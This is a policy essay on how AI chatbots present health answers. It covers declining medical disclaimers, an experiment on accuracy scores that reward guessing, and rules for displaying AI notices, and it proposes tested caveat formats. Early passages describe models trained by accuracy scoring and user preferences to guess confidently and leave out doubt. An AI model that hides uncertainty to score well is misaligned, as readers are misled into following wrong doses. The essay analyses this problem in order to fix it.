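| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

For GPT-5, the safeguard removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject it for all four models. When the questions included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

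Stating the penalty was not enough by itself. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time. People using a chatbot also rarely say how sure they want it to be.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage developers from adopting a useful safeguard. It doesn't measure how much of today's guessing comes from such scores. The argument also explains why models don't refuse to answer better than it explains why they don't hedge. A grader would probably accept "I'm not sure, but I think it's 4 grams" if 4 grams is the right answer, so a model would lose no points by expressing doubt. The bias in preference training is a more likely reason that models leave the doubt out.

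### The decline of medical disclaimers

Models have also largely stopped adding disclaimers to medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common patient questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% among models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

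The 2022 starting point is weak because it rests on one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The decline also looks gradual partly because of averaging. One of the nine models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash, included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, while the other eight averaged just over 1%. Most developers had therefore already reached the 2025 level in 2024. Of the four 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included no disclaimers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet included them in 1.8% of answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1%.

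The subject of the question made a large difference:

| Subject | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) | All models, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 80.7% | 12.6% |
| Symptoms and treatment | 27.3% | 14.1% |
| Emergencies | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Test results | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Medication safety and interactions | 0.3% | 2.5% |

Even the 2022 model hardly ever included a disclaimer when answering questions about drug doses. The high disclaimer rate that year came mainly from mental health questions, and without them it would have been about 13%.

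Sharma and colleagues see the decline in disclaimers as the loss of a safeguard. They argue that even an accurate model is no substitute for a doctor, and that fluent answers without disclaimers may lead people to overestimate the model's authority. They want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer that reflects how serious the question is.

The decline could also mean that developers have removed boilerplate as their models improved. On X-rays, mammograms and photographs of skin, the more accurate models included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Newer models were probably also more accurate, though, so this does not show that developers dropped disclaimers because the answers were better. The study's image averages also need caution, because the overall rate for 2025 is 1.05%, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash alone included disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type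 of image.

The result also depends on what counted as a disclaimer. The researchers counted statements that the model was not a medical professional, such as "I am an AI", but not advice to see a doctor. A model that replaced "I am not a doctor" with "Call an ambulance if your face droops" would therefore appear to have become less safe, although the new sentence is more useful. The researchers also used the developers' programming interfaces, which leave out any notice that an app displays around the answer.

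Experiments have found little benefit from general disclaimers, so losing them probably did less harm than it might seem from the fall from 26.3% to 0.97%. Losing specific caveats as well would be more worrying, but this study did not measure them. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the figures may not describe the chatbots of late 2026. A new count should record general disclaimers, specific caveats and advice to seek care separately.

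### What developers ask for and what users reward

Developers publish guidelines for how their models should behave. OpenAI's rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, according to Kalai and colleagues, who call the ranking vague. It does not specify how heavily to penalise a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and no answer earns zero. A model that is 80% sure of a paracetamol limit should give it if a wrong answer loses one point, but not if it loses nine. No single penalty would suit every question, since, as the researchers point out, an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift.

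Guidelines also conflict with what users like. Users praised uncluttered layouts in CNTI's interviews, and participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment were put off by "I'm not sure, but…". A company that judges its product by repeat visits may therefore favour tidy, confident answers.

Short answers also take less time and computing power to produce. But a company that wants an uncluttered screen can cut either background detail or caveats, with very different effects on safety. The man with toothache would lose little without a paragraph on how the liver breaks down paracetamol, but he might miss the error if the answer left out "Check this figure against the packet".

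User ratings are a poor guide to which of these to cut. People can see at once that an answer is long or hesitant, but they may not learn until much later, if ever, that it was wrong. If the man rates the answer before he checks the packet, he may reward its tidy layout and confident tone even though it gave him the wrong dose.

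## Rules and tests for displaying AI answers

A company that adds caveats to its chatbot's answers may lose customers to one that leaves them out, unless the law makes both companies add them. Several laws and official guidelines already govern how organisations display notices about AI, but most of them only make sure people know that AI is involved:

| Rule | What people should learn | Subject of the notice | Status in December 2026 |
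|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 3030 | That AI generated a message about their health, and how to reach a human | Use of AI | In force |
| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | That they are dealing with an AI system | Use of AI | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| "Clear and conspicuous" standard of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Any fact an advertiser has to disclose | Neither AI nor error in particular | Current guidance |
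| FTC policy on AI accuracy | That a company has steered its AI away from what users expect | The system's aims | Proposed in July 2026 |
| FDA guidance on decision software for health professionals | What a recommendation rests on, and what is unknown | Chance of error | Revised in January 2026, not binding |

### California's notice for each medium

California's governor signed AB 3030 on 28 September 2024, according to Wrigley's *California AB 3030* (2024), and AI Law Wiki's *California AB 3030* lists it as in force. It applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. The text of the law, in Counsel Stack's *California § 1339.75* (2024), requires a notice that AI generated the message and fixes where the notice goes:

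| Medium | Position of the notice |
|---|---|
| Letter or email | Prominently at the beginning |
| Online chat | Prominently throughout |
| Audio | Spoken at the start and the end |
| Video | Prominently throughout |

The message must also explain how to contact a human, which gives a worried patient a way to follow up. Messages about appointments and bills don't need a notice.

The permanent notice in a chat resembles the footers that regular chatbot users stop noticing, but a patient who writes to her clinic twice a year has less chance to get used to it.

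A clinic can leave out both the notice and the contact instructions if a licensed health professional has read and reviewed the message. This gives clinics a reason to have someone check what the AI wrote. But the law does not define a careful review, and a doctor who approves fifty drafts between appointments may miss a wrong dose. The patient would then receive the error without being told that AI wrote the message.

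LexBlog notes that the law does not directly regulate the content of these messages, so an email with the wrong dose can comply if the notice is at the top. The law also does not cover companies that offer chatbots directly to the public, so the man with toothache is covered only if he asks his clinic.

### Europe's rule for chatbots

Article 50 of the AI Act does apply to the companies behind public chatbots, which must design their systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets this duty. The guidelines are not binding, but a company that breaks Article 50 itself risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower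 for smaller businesses.

The notice must be clear and distinguishable, and must appear by the start of the first interaction. A notice fails if it is vague, such as "Services on this website use AI", or if people can easily miss it, for example because it is in the terms of use or under several layers of menus. The Commission recommends using simple words and putting notices close to where people type or read.

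One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. For riskier uses, including health advice, the Commission expects that companies will probably need to repeat the notice periodically. It also warns of "banner blindness", in which people get used to notices and stop paying attention to them. Following both pieces of advice is hard, because each reminder makes the next one more familiar. A company could reduce the problem by showing reminders at particular moments, such as when a user asks about a dose.

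Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Commission has approved a code of practice on AI-generated content as adequate. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the duties to mark AI-generated content and label deepfakes, but it does not cover the duty to tell people that a chatbot is AI. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, but no extra time to tell people they were talking to an AI.

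The rule concerns the use of AI, so a heading that reads "AI Overview" could satisfy it even if readers have to click to see the sentence about possible mistakes.

### What counts as easy to see

The FTC polices deceptive business practices and has spent years defining what makes a disclosure visible. Its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) require disclosures to be "difficult to miss" and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. Online, they must also be "unavoidable".

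One of the FTC's examples closely resembles Google's hidden disclaimer. An influencer endorses a product in a post, but readers have to click "more" to see the influencer's connection to the manufacturer. This disclosure is inadequate because people can see the endorsement without seeing the disclosure. A disclosure that is clear on a computer but not on a phone is also inadequate. If an advertisement targets older people, the FTC judges the disclosure by what older people can see and understand.

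The guides interpret the law on endorsements, so they do not by themselves make Google's design unlawful, but they show that a regulator can define visibility without specifying a type size. The FTC (2013) also advised online advertisers to build a limit into the claim itself when practical, instead of adding a separate disclosure. A chatbot that followed this advice would write "up to 4 grams a day for a healthy adult" rather than "4 grams" with a note about liver disease at the end.

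The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026) argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers an AI system's answers away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law. The proposal says consumers expect these systems to aim for "truthful and accurate outputs" (quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*). A company could avoid the problem by disclosing what its system is designed to do.

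According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, the disclosure would have to be more prominent the further the system departs from users' expectations. That principle would suit caveats too, since readers most need warnings about dangers they would not expect. But the proposed statement would create no new legal obligations by itself. It also concerns deliberate steering, whereas the developer of a chatbot that gives 6 grams by mistake was still aiming for accuracy.

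### Software that helps doctors decide

The FDA comes closest to regulating how software communicates its chance of error. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that in 2016 Congress exempted some decision software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

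The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends ways to meet that condition. For example, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure should identify the medical guidelines it follows, explain in plain language how its developers built and tested it, and show how the patient's details match the criteria for each treatment. It should also show the doctor if a laboratory result is missing. The FDA recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first, with further detail available, and says that some developers may need to test whether their design works for users.

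The agency is worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. It considers this bias worse in emergencies, when doctors have no time to look at other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore does not qualify for the exemption, however well its suggestions are explained.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports complaints that the FDA's 2022 guidance added conditions Congress had not written into the law and held back useful software. In the current version, the FDA says it will not enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

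Software that makes recommendations to patients cannot use the exemption and counts as a device, though the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for some lower-risk software. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify because a product's status depends on what its maker intends it for.

None of these rules would clearly have required a caveat under the answer "6 grams". A regulator would also need a way to test whether such a caveat is good enough.

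### How companies test a drug label

Before a company sells a nonprescription drug or substantially changes its label, the FDA sometimes requires the company to show that ordinary people understand the label. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) describes how to test this.

The company first chooses the messages that matter most, such as the dose or who should not take the drug, and sets a target for each before the study begins. A message needs a target if misunderstanding it could cause serious harm, so general advice about a healthy diet doesn't need one.

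A poor label could meet the target by chance, so the FDA requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to meet it. Suppose the target is 90% and 400 people take part. If 92% of them understand the message, the label fails because the lower end is about 89%. If 94% understand it, the lower end is about 91% and the label passes. Typically the label has to pass on every main message. If only the average counted, a label could pass despite one dangerous misunderstanding, as could have happened with the contraceptive label's warning about blood clots.

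The study must include people who read poorly, in roughly the same proportion as in the population. The FDA wants researchers to measure reading ability with a short test, because years of schooling don't reliably indicate it. It recommends writing labels at a fourth- to fifth-grade level, roughly that of a ten-year-old.

The FDA advises testing a drug label with questions that require people to apply it to a case. In one example, people are told a boy's age and weight and must say how many teaspoons his mother should give him. In another, they must say whether a pregnant woman may take the drug. They are then asked why, because someone who guesses yes or no has a 50% chance of being right. The FDA also advises against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer when it is correct, because people who don't know may choose it as the responsible thing to do. Surveys that ask whether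 an AI disclaimer would make people seek a second opinion have the same weakness.

The agency acknowledges that this method does not predict what people will do with the drug at home, and recommends a separate "actual use" study for that.

### A test for AI health answers

The approach used in label studies could also work for AI answers, with two changes. Researchers who test labels assume that the label is correct, but a test of AI answers would have to include errors to find out whether readers catch them. It should also record what readers do, since they can understand a caveat and still ignore it.

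Suppose a company wants to test format B, which puts "Check this figure against the packet before you take any" under a dose. It could proceed as follows:

1. Recruit 1,200 adults, including 300 with limited literacy, and give each of them a packet of dummy paracetamol tablets with the normal printed label.
2. Have everyone use the chatbot for nine ordinary health questions, all of which it answers correctly.
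3. For the tenth question, about the daily limit for paracetamol, show a random half of each literacy group "4 grams" and the other half "6 grams", in the same format.
4. Ask everyone to count out the most an adult may take in a day. At 500 milligrams a tablet, the right number is eight.
5. Tell everyone the correct limit before they leave.

The nine correct answers matter because many experiments on AI advice make half of the answers wrong, which could make people wary. The group that sees "4 grams" is needed as a control because a format that made people reject every answer would otherwise look like a success.

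The regulator could require in advance that fewer than 30% of readers follow the wrong answer and more than 85% follow the right one. These figures are illustrative, and 30% may be far too lenient for a dangerous dose. In a made-up example, 156 of the 600 people who saw "6 grams" (26%) count out too many tablets, with a confidence interval that ends just under 30%. Of the 600 who saw "4 grams", 540 (90%) count out eight, with a lower limit of about 87%, so the format meets both targets.

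But suppose the 156 people who followed the wrong answer include 60 of the 150 with limited literacy (40%) and 96 of the other 450 (21%). The format has then failed the readers who most need it, which the overall result hides but a separate target for people with limited literacy would reveal. Because that group has only 150 people, its upper limit would stay below 30% only if no more than about 33 of them followed the wrong answer.

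A full test would include other kinds of error, such as a missing warning for people on warfarin or a false assurance that chest pain can wait. The company should choose these from mistakes its own model has made, because almost any format would pass if the errors were invented and obvious. It should also run the test with a plain format to find out whether the caveat made any difference or the packet alone was enough.

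People behave differently when researchers are watching, so the company would still need something like an actual use study. It could randomly assign users to one of two formats, have experts review a sample of the answers afterwards, and ask the people who received wrong ones what they did. The study would have to rely on errors the model made on its own, because planting dangerous errors in answers to real patients would be unethical. A good model would give few wrong answers, so the sample would need to be large.

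### What health benchmarks leave out

Current health benchmarks test models without human readers. Some use questions from medical exams. Others, such as OpenAI's HealthBench, grade a model's replies to realistic conversations against criteria written by doctors. A reply can earn points for expressing uncertainty or recommending urgent care, as well as for factual accuracy.

A benchmark that scores only the text of a reply does not show whether a patient notices the recommendation. The reply would get the same score whether the key warning was displayed at the top or behind a click. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people using AI models named a relevant condition far less often than the models did alone. A benchmark that tested only the models would not have shown this gap.

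Benchmarks are much cheaper than human tests and can cover thousands of questions overnight. It makes sense to use benchmarks to find where a model goes wrong, then use human tests to see whether the format protects people from those mistakes.

### The case for a fair-balance duty

A fair-balance duty for AI could require that any caveat that might prevent serious harm be at least as easy to notice and understand as the claim it limits. Format A would fail because it puts the dose in bold and the disclaimer behind a link. Format B would probably pass, but only a test could confirm that.

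The strongest reason for such a duty is that the company controls everything the reader sees and can compare formats on a large scale, while the reader sees one answer and may never learn that it was wrong. Existing rules also leave a gap, since a company can announce that its chatbot is AI and still put a dangerous figure in bold.

The duty is easiest to justify for known risks, such as taking ibuprofen with warfarin. The objections to it are more serious when the risk is an unknown mistake.

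### When the developer doesn't know which answer is wrong

An AI developer has no list of its model's future errors, so a duty to disclose errors is best based on measured error rates for each subject, such as drug doses.

The earlier break-even condition shows how the rate could trigger a more cautious format. With the invented readers of formats A and B, caution lowered the share of wrong answers followed by 20 percentage points and the share of right answers followed by 10. If r is the harm of following a wrong answer divided by the cost of rejecting a right one, the cautious format is worthwhile when the error rate is above

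1 ÷ (1 + 2r).

The values of r below are also invented:

| What the answer advises | r | Use the cautious format above an error rate of |
|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | 1 | 33% |
| Water the plant once a week | 2 | 20% |
| Take this dose | 50 | 1% |
| There is no need to see a doctor | 50 | 1% |

The rule has to depend on what the answer advises as well as its subject. An AI might answer a question about chest pain with "Call an ambulance" or "There is no need to see a doctor." A warning that makes people hesitate could be deadly with the first answer and life-saving with the second.

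To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below 1%, a developer would need to test it on about 300 randomly chosen questions if it made no mistakes, or about 775 if it made three. This is practical for one subject, though each new model would need a new test. The questions would also have to vary in wording, because even the best models in Kelly and colleagues' study were much less reliable across repeated attempts and close variants of a question than on a single try.

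If a company had to add warnings only for errors it found, it would have a reason not to look for them. An independent tester should therefore choose the questions and keep them secret until the test. Even then, an AI with a good average score can still make a rare but deadly mistake, such as confusing two drugs with similar names.

### Who gets the blame

A required warning might help the company more than the reader. After an overdose, the company's lawyers could point to the warning that told the reader to check the packet. If every answer carries such a warning, the company may also feel less pressure to correct the model.

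Legislators could reduce this risk by stating that a notice does not excuse a wrong answer. The Air Canada ruling supports this position, although one Canadian decision does not settle the law in other countries. It would also help to require companies to show through testing that people who see the notice make fewer dangerous mistakes.

That reply only partly succeeds, because a company that passed the test might use the result as a new defence. A pass shows that a format protects most readers, and the law should not treat it as evidence that the injured person was careless. It would also be fairer to require that any warning to check something include a practical way to do so. AB 3030 does this by making clinics explain how to reach a human.

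### Wording that goes out of date

A warning written for a model that gets one answer in five wrong will sound exaggerated once the model gets only one in fifty wrong, and readers may learn to ignore it. New technology can also make rules about where a warning must appear out of date. For example, a chatbot that speaks and displays text in the same conversation does not fit neatly into California's list of media.

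Regulators can avoid much of this by requiring caveats to work instead of prescribing their wording. The company would choose the caveat, show that it works, and test it again after a substantial change to the display or the model's error rates. The FDA treats labels in a similar way when it asks for a new study after a major change. A company could also remove a caveat that no longer helps, which a fixed wording would not allow.

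The main drawback is cost, since a study with 1,200 people is a small expense for Google but a large one for a start-up. Models may also change before the results are ready. Under the EU's code of practice, a company can follow an approved method or show that its own works as well. As a similar compromise, regulators could publish a few tested formats for doses, drug combinations and emergencies that any company could copy, and require new studies only from companies that want to use a different one.

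### Who decides what is true

Any test that counts wrong answers needs someone to decide which answers are wrong. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The objection is to the FTC's proposal, but it would also apply to a broad fair-balance duty. An agency that could demand caveats on answers about economics or immigration could use them to discredit views it disliked.

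The objection is much weaker for the maximum dose of paracetamol, which regulators already approve for the packet. A duty limited to facts like this would not require an agency to settle a political argument, and would resemble the factual warnings that the FDA defends in drug advertising. It would be harder to apply to medical questions on which experts disagree, but the regulator could check whether readers know afterwards that experts disagree, without deciding who is right.
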